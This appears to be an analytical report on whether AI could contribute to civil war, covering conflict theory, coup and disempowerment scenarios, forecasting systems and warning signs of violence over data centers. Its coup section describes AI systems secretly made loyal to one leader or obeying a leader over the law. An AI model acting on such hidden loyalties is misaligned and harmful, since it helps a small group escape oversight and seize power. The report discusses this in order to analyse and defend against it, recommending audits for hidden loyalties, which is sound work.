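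In 2010 Turchin forecast a decade of growing instability. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) found that demonstrations and riots increased sharply in the United States and several western European countries. None of those countries had a civil war, though, and other theories could also explain the increase.

In Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, Yascha Mounk replies that Turchin uses "elite" inconsistently, sometimes for anyone with a degree and sometimes only for people in rare positions such as elected office. Mounk points out that only about 5 percent of recent American graduates were unemployed when he wrote, and that there have always been too many aspiring novelists and professors. He attributes recent upheaval mainly to the working-class voters who turned to Donald Trump, rather than to frustrated academics.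 Large-scale job losses from AI would weaken his argument about graduates, but not his objection to Turchin's definition.

Turchin's collaborators Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) examined 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* and concluded that their consequences were largely unpredictable. About half involved some kind of civil war, according to Jehn's *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis*. The database includes only societies that were already in crisis, so it does not follow that half of all societies with too many graduates have civil wars. Hoyer (2025) studied four societies in crisis that avoided the worst through reform, including England in the mid-nineteenth century.

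### The commitment problem

Wars are so costly that both sides would usually do better to agree in advance on the result they expect. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may fight anyway, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. Suppose a group would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over. On average, fighting gives the group:

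p(1 − d)

A group's opponent can offer it as much as it would expect to gain by fighting and keep what the war would have destroyed, so a bargain that suits both always exists. Such a bargain is hard to reach when power is about to shift, because the side growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep the bargain later.

An invented example shows why the speed of the shift matters. Two sides are dividing an income of 1 a year for ten years. The weaker side has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, and a war would destroy 20 percent of the income and leave the rest to the winner. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 a year to the weaker side, or 4 in total. Next year, new technology will cut its chance of winning to 10 percent, and its opponent will then need to offer it only 0.08 a year. Even if the opponent gave up all of the first year's income, the weaker side would get only 1.72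 over ten years, so it does better to fight at once. If its chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, the same deal would be worth 4.24, and it could accept peace.

Powell wrote mainly about wars between countries, but he also applied the idea to factions within a country. Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, uses the American Civil War as an example. Abraham Lincoln promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed. But the slave states expected to lose influence as more free states joined the Union, and his promise could not bind later presidents or Congresses.

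AI could shift power unusually fast. A government or company close to a decisive lead might sincerely promise to share the benefits, but its rivals would doubt that it would keep the promise once it no longer needed them. People who have real power now but expect to lose it, such as generals or a rival party, would have the strongest reason to fight early, while they still have a chance of winning. The two sides could also bargain over the shift itself, for example by slowing the use of new systems or giving both sides access to them. Such a deal works only if each side can check that the other is keeping it.

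### Whether AI creates two sides

A civil war requires people to stay on one of two sides for months or years. This is harder when a dispute splits people along different lines from their party, ethnicity or region. Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway estimated in 2012 that civil war was nearly 12 times less likely where class, region and religion cut across ethnic groups than where they coincided with them.

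In the United States, both parties are still divided internally over AI, and governors from each have restricted data centers. A farmer and an environmentalist who oppose the same data center may vote for different parties. However, Democrats are more hostile to data centers than Republicans are, and if that gap grew, AI could become another issue that divides the country along party lines.

Opponents also lack most of what rebels need. American civilians own nearly 400 million guns, so weapons would be easy to find, but gun owners disagree about AI and have not organized around it. The hundreds of local groups fighting data centers have experience with petitions and lawsuits but not with supplying an armed force, and they control no territory. European opponents also have far fewer guns.

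A rebellion could overcome these weaknesses if soldiers and officials joined it. In Spain in 1936, only part of the army rose against the government, so neither side could win quickly, and the war lasted almost three years. There is no public sign that any Western army is divided over AI. Soldiers would be more likely to split over an unlawful order, such as one to help a president stay in office after losing an election.

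### War between builders and opponents

The best-known prediction of a war over AI comes from Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he argued that people would divide over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans. "Cosmists" would see building them as humanity's purpose, while "Terrans" would try to stop them because the machines might wipe out humanity. He expected a war later this century that could kill billions of people.

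For a civil war to break out, machines far more intelligent than humans must first seem achievable. Large numbers of people must then side with either the Cosmists, who want to build them, or the Terrans, who want to prevent it. The Terrans must also conclude that no law will stop the Cosmists, and both sides must gain control of armed forces. The Terrans would have reason to attack early, because they could not win once the machines existed. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem.

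Leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so the first step has largely happened, and the second has begun. But two armies seem very unlikely to form. Many people want the benefits of AI, but few would die for the right to build a superior species. Opponents would also find it much easier to win an election than a war. If one government banned such machines and another built them, the conflict would be between countries rather than within one.

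### Displaced professionals

*Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by RAND researcher Timothy Heath, uses Turchin's theory to describe how job losses could lead to war. In this scenario, AI that matches human ability replaces lawyers, analysts and programmers. Some of them turn against the leaders who promoted AI and win over workers whose living standards have long stagnated. The state tries to suppress the revolt, and the fighting grows into a civil war or revolution.

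Heath thinks liberal democracies could be especially vulnerable, because they are less willing than dictatorships to control ambitious people through purges and violence. Goldstone's results give this little support, since full democracies were not significantly more at risk than full autocracies. A dismissed lawyer in a democracy also has easier ways to fight back than armed revolt, such as running for office. The move from organized opposition to armed revolt is therefore the least likely step in this scenario.

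The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| AI displaces professionals on a large scale within ten years | 30% |
| Governments fail to compensate them or find them other work | 40% |
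| Some of them help to form an armed movement | 5% |
| The movement survives the state's first attempts to destroy it | 20% |
| The police or army splits, and the fighting becomes a civil war | 20% |

Multiplying the five estimates gives 0.024 percent, or about one chance in 4,200. Adding five percentage points to the first estimate, 30 percent, increases the result by a sixth, while adding five points to the third, 5 percent, doubles it. Doubling all five multiplies the result by 32, to about one chance in 130. People who agree about how many jobs AI will take could therefore still disagree greatly about the risk of war.

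This kind of calculation can also understate the risk. A single event, such as a deep recession, could make several steps more likely at once. Anyone can make an outcome look remote by splitting the path to it into more steps and giving each a modest probability.

### A seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a different route, in which AI helps people seize power. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and civil servants, but advanced AI could replace them. The danger would be greatest if AI systems obeyed one leader instead of the law, if someone had secretly made them loyal to himself, or if a small group had sole access to the most capable systems. The group could come from a government, an army or an AI company. In one scenario from *The future of AI*, by the European think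 tank CFG, a few firms become so powerful that even governments cannot challenge them.

A civil war would require AI that could do much of the work of soldiers and officials, a group that controlled it without effective oversight, and an attempt to take power. The attempt would also have to fail partway, leaving each side with enough force to keep fighting. That outcome is unusual, since most coups are over within days. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded.

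In December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours. Machines programmed to obey the president might have used force. AI could therefore make a coup more likely to succeed without making a long war more likely, because opponents might have no means left to fight.

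Even so, this is probably the most plausible way for AI to help cause a civil war in a rich country. The state already contains weapons, fighters and chains of command, so nobody would need to build a rebel army from nothing. Resistance might come from another branch of the armed forces or from regional governments, and most of those resisting would be defending a constitution rather than opposing AI. Davidson and his colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones, which would also make it harder for any one group to gain a sudden lead.

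### A state that no longer needs its people

Governments depend on their people for taxes, labor and soldiers, which gives even people without a vote some bargaining power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove this dependence. They compare the effect to the "resource curse", in which rulers who live off oil revenue have less reason to invest in their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how the dependence could disappear without a coup or any hostile plan, as companies and governments replace people with AI one decision at a time.

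In this scenario, AI does most paid work and becomes the government's main source of revenue. Machines then replace many police and soldiers, and the government lets wages, benefits and political rights decline. People would have more reason to revolt but less chance of success. A general strike would achieve little if machines did the work, and there would be few human soldiers to win over. China's use of facial recognition against protests is an early, limited example of a state relying less on people to keep order.

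War could break out during the transition if people noticed that they were losing power, agreed on what was happening, and organized to act while they still had some. Such a response is the most doubtful part of the scenario, because the change would be gradual and would bring cheaper goods and services. Many people might recognize the danger only after they could no longer do much about it.

Fearon and Laitin estimated that a typical country had a 10 percent chance of civil war over a decade, but 21 percent if it relied on oil exports. They suggest that oil makes control of the state more valuable while leaving its administration weak. AI would also make control of the state more valuable, but it could make the administration much stronger. A country might therefore be most at risk if AI produced great wealth before its government had reliable automated security forces. Norway shows that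 large oil revenues need not weaken a democracy that already has strong institutions.

### A national government against its regions

Governments at different levels already disagree about state AI laws and data centers. For such a dispute to become a civil war, the federal government would have to override a state's rules, and the state would have to lose in court and refuse to obey. Federal agents or troops would then have to enforce the decision. The governor would have to order armed resistance, and enough state police or National Guard members would have to follow that order.

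American history suggests that a dispute between a state and the federal government over AI would stop short of armed conflict. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent in paratroopers and took command of the Guard, which obeyed him. States and the federal government can also leave a conflict between their laws unresolved for years. Many states have legalized marijuana although federal law still bans it, and federal agents mostly leave buyers alone.

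Catalonia came closer to breaking with Spain in 2017, when its government held an independence referendum that Spain's highest court had banned, and then declared independence. Spain removed the regional government and prosecuted its leaders, some of whom fled abroad. Catalonia had its own language, a richer economy than most of the country and a police force of about 17,000, but the police accepted orders from Madrid and nobody organized an armed revolt. A dispute over AI rules would give people much less reason to fight than a claim to nationhood.

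The risk of civil war would be higher if the AI dispute became part of a larger one, such as a contested presidential election in which states recognized different winners. Some soldiers and police might then accept a governor's argument for disobeying Washington. If a state contained data centers that the national government considered essential, their presence would affect how hard each side fought.

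### Published forecasts

No one appears to have published a probability for a civil war over AI. Heath describes such a war as possible but doesn't say how likely it is. Turchin expects a severe shock within about a decade, but not necessarily a war.

Several people have estimated the probability of an American civil war from any cause. In 2017 the journalist Thomas Ricks asked a group of national security experts about the following 10 to 15 years, and their estimates averaged about 35 percent. In 2024 Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, put the probability at 35 to 40 percent. By "civil war" he meant states refusing to follow federal decisions more than armed fighting, so it could happen without any deaths.

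Barbara Walter, a political scientist, wrote in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022) that factional partial democracies have a risk of civil war of just under 4 percent a year, which adds up to about a third over ten years if it stays the same (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Fearon and Laitin estimated the risk for a high-income country at about 1 percent over ten years. The estimates differ mainly because Walter compares the United States with countries that have similar politics, most of which are much poorer and have weaker armies and police. The lower figure is therefore probably closer to the actual risk in the United States. It may still be too low, because very few rich countries have been as polarized as the United States is now.

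These forecasts concern one country, and nearly all the evidence on disputes over AI comes from the United States and Europe. Most civil wars start in poorer countries, where opinion about AI can be very different. In Nigeria, which already has several armed conflicts, Public First found strong support for data centers. AI could still make civil war more likely in such countries if it destroyed jobs and tax revenue, or if a government used imported surveillance systems against an excluded group. Rebels would probably fight for territory or control of the government, with AI as one complaint among many.

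## Which warning signs to watch

Several research groups publish forecasts of political violence, and one updates its forecasts weekly. None forecasts conflict over AI specifically, but their record gives a good idea of how predictable such a conflict would be.

### How well forecasts work

Goldstone and colleagues built their model for the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds. They tested how well it would have forecast civil wars and similar crises from 1995 to 2004, using only the data available at the time. Each year they flagged the 20% of countries with the highest estimated risk. The table counts country-years, each of which is one country in one year.

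| | Crisis began | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 crises and gave no warning in 81 percent of the calm country-years. But a crisis followed only 7 percent of its warnings. Someone who predicted calm for every country in every year would have been right 98 percent of the time but missed every crisis, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when the event is rare.

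The warnings were still informative, because a crisis was about 24 times as likely in a flagged country-year as in an unflagged one. Some false alarms may also have been early rather than wrong. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that enter the highest-risk tenth have a crisis within five years.

The model performed best from 1995 to 2004, the years the original test covered, and declined afterward. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A model built on twentieth-century data could easily miss a crisis in which AI played a large part.

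Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict. It covers every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, also squares of land about 55 kilometers across. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports no conflict deaths in 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of the monthly records for the squares. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a simple forecast of no change.

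A single-number forecast can also hide a small chance of many deaths. A forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60 percent chance of two deaths or a 1 percent chance of 120, and a government would prepare very differently for each. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked 13 teams to forecast the probability of different death tolls.

VIEWS can also predict too much violence near places that have recently had some. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and a rival model called ShapeFinder predicted this for eight. Seven squares had more than seven deaths. This one example doesn't show how often VIEWS makes this mistake.

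ACLED runs a third system, the Conflict Alert System. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, it forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country and province over the next six four-week periods. It uses recent riots and protests as inputs but does not forecast them. ACLED defines violence against civilians as the work of organized armed groups, so a lone gunman at a councilman's door may not count. Violence over AI could therefore increase greatly without affecting these forecasts.

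### Why the start of a conflict is hard to predict

Forecasters do much better at predicting that a conflict will continue or resume than at predicting a new one. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, studied more than 190 countries and counted a conflict as starting when a month with deaths followed a month without any. The monthly chance of a conflict starting was close to 40 percent just after the last one stopped and about 0.2 percent after ten years of peace. Almost 90 percent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous conflict.

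A model based only on when a country last had a conflict looked accurate overall, but it did no better than chance in countries that had been peaceful for ten years. To improve on it, Mueller and Rauh used a computer to sort more than 4 million newspaper articles into 30 topics. Before outbreaks in long-peaceful countries, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in other months, and less about trade and the economy. Given one month that preceded such an outbreak and one that did not, their topic-based model ranked the first as riskier 79 percent of the time.

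Adding the Task Force's variables or the prices of a country's main exports did not reliably improve these forecasts. Something can contribute to conflict and still be a poor predictor of it, because it may also occur in many places that stay peaceful. This could be true of job losses from AI.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a warning system monitors 100,000 towns, and one in 1,000 will see serious violence. The system flags 80 percent of those towns and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

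- Of the 100 towns that will see violence, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the 99,900 that will not, it flags 4,995.

Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged towns, or about 1.6 percent, will see violence. In general, if b is the base rate, s is the share of violent places the system catches and f is the share of peaceful places it wrongly flags:

chance of violence in a flagged place = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

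Catching every violent town would raise the share of flagged towns that turn violent to only about 2 percent. Reducing the percentage of peaceful towns wrongly flagged from 5 to 1 would raise that share to about 7 percent. A warning system for rare events therefore gains more from fewer false alarms than from greater sensitivity.

A second sign helps if it is independent of the first. If the system flagged a town only when two equally good, independent signs both appeared, about 20 percent of the flagged towns would see violence, but the system would catch only 64 of the 100 towns where violence occurs. Signs of conflict over AI are rarely independent, however. One bitter hearing can lead to angry posts, arrests and threats in the same week, and national news coverage can make all of them more visible.

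People also tend to forget the base rate when they see a striking detail. IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, compares forecasting to medicine. A pale patient may be in danger, but a good doctor first asks how often similar patients fall seriously ill.

A 1.6 percent chance can still justify doing something. Mueller and Rauh weigh the cost of intervening against the damage it might prevent. A simplified version of their rule is to act if:

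cost of acting < q × p × D

Here q is the chance of violence, p is the chance that the measure prevents it, and D is the damage the violence would do. A measure with a 50 percent chance of preventing violence that would do $10 million of damage is worth up to about $80,000 in each flagged town. A mediator and a guard at a heated hearing would cost much less than that. Putting hundreds of residents under surveillance might not, and it could also create new grievances.

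Vague warnings make it impossible to learn from false alarms. The New York police analysts quoted by Gizmodo wrote only that AI "may fuel" unrest, which would be hard to prove wrong. If they had given a probability and defined the event, anyone could check their record. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who says 10 percent scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if it does. The best forecaster is the one with the lowest average score over many forecasts.

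### What online threats can show

The Soufan Center, which has surveyed online comments about AI and data centers at least twice, reported in November 2025 that threats to sabotage data centers had multiplied over the previous year. Many commenters named chief executives and mentioned their wealth. One of the most common themes was that people should destroy data centers before the centers destroyed their livelihoods.

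The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) draws on some posts that analysts studied by hand and others that they collected automatically. A small but growing number were violent, and some of the worst appeared during local disputes over construction. The analysts also found messages supporting the man accused of attacking Altman's home, though far fewer than Luigi Mangione had received.

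Neither survey gives a sample size or the share of comments that were violent. If violent comments doubled while all comments about data centers tripled, the violent share would fall by a third. The total number of comments probably did grow as opposition spread. According to the Counter Extremism Project, the Soufan Center identified hundreds of threatening posts, which were a small fraction of the discussion.

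The 2025 survey was right to warn that threats might soon lead to attacks, but it was less useful for predicting the targets. It emphasized sabotage of data centers, but the two clearest American attacks of 2026 began at people's homes.

GNET argues from selected examples that anti-technology content on social media could draw people toward violence. Examples can show how this might happen, but not how many people see the same content and do nothing. GNET also cites a study in which American adults who feared technology more were more likely to support political violence, though this finding concerns opinions rather than attacks.

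Attackers often reveal their plans, but few of the people who post threats go on to attack. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that 64 percent had told family or friends that they intended to act. The study covered only people already known to be terrorists, so it doesn't show how many others talk about violence and never attempt it. Many of those others are joking, venting or trying to frighten someone.

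A person may also go quiet before an attack, as Moreno-Gama did on Stop AI's forum, and then there are no new posts to monitor.

The Counter Extremism Project advises analysts to check whether someone has a specific target, has done reconnaissance, has the means to attack and is moving toward action. These are better signs than hostility to AI because far fewer harmless people show them.

### Signs worth tracking

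The table lists nine warning signs and two signs that tensions are easing. Most of the figures are for the United States. Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative has counted threats to local officials over all issues, not only data centers.

| Sign | Path | Latest value | Published by | Change that would matter | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on people and deaths per quarter | All | Two US attacks clearly over AI in April–June 2026, with no deaths | No quarterly count; CSIS and ISD count attacks for all causes | Three or more attacks in a quarter, or repeated killings | Old kinds of violence with a new label |
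| Organized groups replace lone attackers | All | Small anarchist cells in Europe; no known US group | Europol and ISD, yearly | One group survives arrests, recruits and attacks repeatedly | False claims, or many cells using one name |
| Threats to local officials | Data centers | No national count | News reports; Princeton, for all issues | More threats per disputed project | More projects, or more news coverage |
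| Legal channels close | Data centers, extinction | Supporters of restrictions won 46 of 47 local votes in November 2026 | Election offices; Data Center Watch | Congress overrides local rules, or officials ignore votes | Fewer wins because developers offer better terms |
| Mainstream groups approve of violence | Extinction, data centers | Many groups distanced themselves from the Altman attack | The groups; the Soufan Center | A large group praises or funds attackers | Anonymous posts mistaken for a group's position |
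| Fast, concentrated layoffs | Jobs | 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in January–November 2026 | Challenger, monthly | Unemployment jumps in one region or occupation as benefits run out | Employers blame AI for other cuts; hiring freezes go uncounted |
| Parties take opposite sides | Data centers, control of AI | Democrats 15 to 20 points more opposed to local data centers in mid-2026 | Annenberg and POLITICO polls | Most Republicans support what most Democrats oppose | Polls that define party supporters differently |
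| Elites split | Control of AI | Disputes remain in courts and legislatures | No regular count | Officials defy final court rulings or recognize rival leaders | Ordinary disagreements and resignations |
| Security forces disobey | Control of AI | No public sign of a division over AI in Western armies | No regular count | Units refuse lawful orders or follow a rival leader | Refusal of an unlawful order, which can protect a democracy |
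| Calming: disputes return to hearings | Data centers | 843 opposition groups in June 2026, up from 833 in March | Data Center Watch, quarterly | Threats fall while attendance at hearings holds steady | People stay away because they are afraid or have given up |
| Calming: displaced workers recover | Jobs | Workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a job | Goldman Sachs | The delay shrinks and pay in new jobs improves | People who stop looking for work drop out of the figures |

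The threshold is three attacks in a quarter because chance alone would rarely produce that many. If attacks averaged two a year and were independent of each other, two or more would occur in about one quarter in 11, but three or more in only about one in 70. Such clusters would be more common if attacks inspire imitators, so three in a quarter would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a lasting rise.

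Deaths are an even less stable measure. ISD found that attackers linked to Islamic State caused the most deaths in the United States in 2025, mainly because one of them killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day. A single mass killing over AI could move the issue from the bottom of a ranking by deaths to the top without any increase in the number of attackers. Counts of attacks can be unstable too. CSIS's dispute with Jensen and Cooter over left-wing violence in 2025 concerned just five plots and attacks in about seven months.

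Headlines can make legal channels look more effective for opponents than they are. For example, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) leaves the word "delayed" out of its title.

Watching more signs also produces more false alarms. If each of the nine warning signs gave a false alarm in 5 percent of quarters, independently of the others, at least one would do so in 37 percent of quarters. Analysts can reduce false alarms by deciding in advance what change would count as a warning and by waiting to see whether it lasts.

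### Signs of sabotage and signs of civil war

More sabotage does not mean civil war is close. The Vulkangruppe's long campaign has not led to an insurgency. Goldstone and colleagues argue that a united and competent government can defeat any insurgency, and that rebels have a better chance when a country's leaders fight each other.

The most useful warning signs of sabotage are close to the act. They include people photographing the substation that supplies a particular data center, small attacks that look like tests, and anarchist publications that name new targets. Photography alone is weak evidence, since journalists and opponents preparing for a hearing also take pictures of these sites. Major events can also attract attackers, as when vandals hit the Mila institute hours before an AI conference.

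Elite splits and disobedience in the security forces are far more important warning signs of civil war than the number of fires. Party alignment matters too, because it could give each side of the dispute millions of supporters. *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (Engelfried, June 2026) reported that opponents of data centers were winning in both Republican and Democratic areas. As long as that continues, neither party has much reason to treat AI as its own cause.

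The signs of civil war may also appear late. Polls and ratings of democracy change over months or years, but soldiers may have to choose a side within hours, as they did in South Korea in 2024. A struggle over who controls AI could begin among officials, officers and company executives, with few threats or protests beforehand. Combining the signs into one score would hide this danger, because a lack of protests would offset a serious split inside the government.

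Sabotage could still contribute to a civil war indirectly. A president might use a series of attacks to justify postponing an election or sending troops into states run by the other party. The attacks would remain small, and the danger would come from the president's response and depend on whether governors, judges and soldiers accepted it.

### When monitoring treats dissent as a threat

Monitoring can distort the signs it is supposed to measure. If police expect trouble at a hearing and send more officers, they will probably make more arrests, which analysts may count as evidence that hearings are becoming dangerous. If people learn that police read their posts, some will move to private groups, and the drop in public threats will look like calm. Agencies that followed the Philadelphia alert described by Sledge and Biddle could record a rising threat only because more people were protesting.

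Treating the wider opposition as extremist could also encourage the belief that peaceful protest is useless, which is one of the conditions the monitoring is meant to detect. The Counter Extremism Project, which warns of this danger, wants data center operators, utilities and local police to share information about threats. It also wants developers to disclose how much energy and water they will use, and residents to have a real chance to appeal.

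Analysts can follow many of the signs in the table without watching individual protesters, because layoffs, polls, court rulings, election results and the public conduct of officials are matters of record. Tracking threats and organized groups, however, requires watching particular people. Police can limit the harm from this monitoring by recording how many of their warnings prove false and deleting information about people they have cleared.
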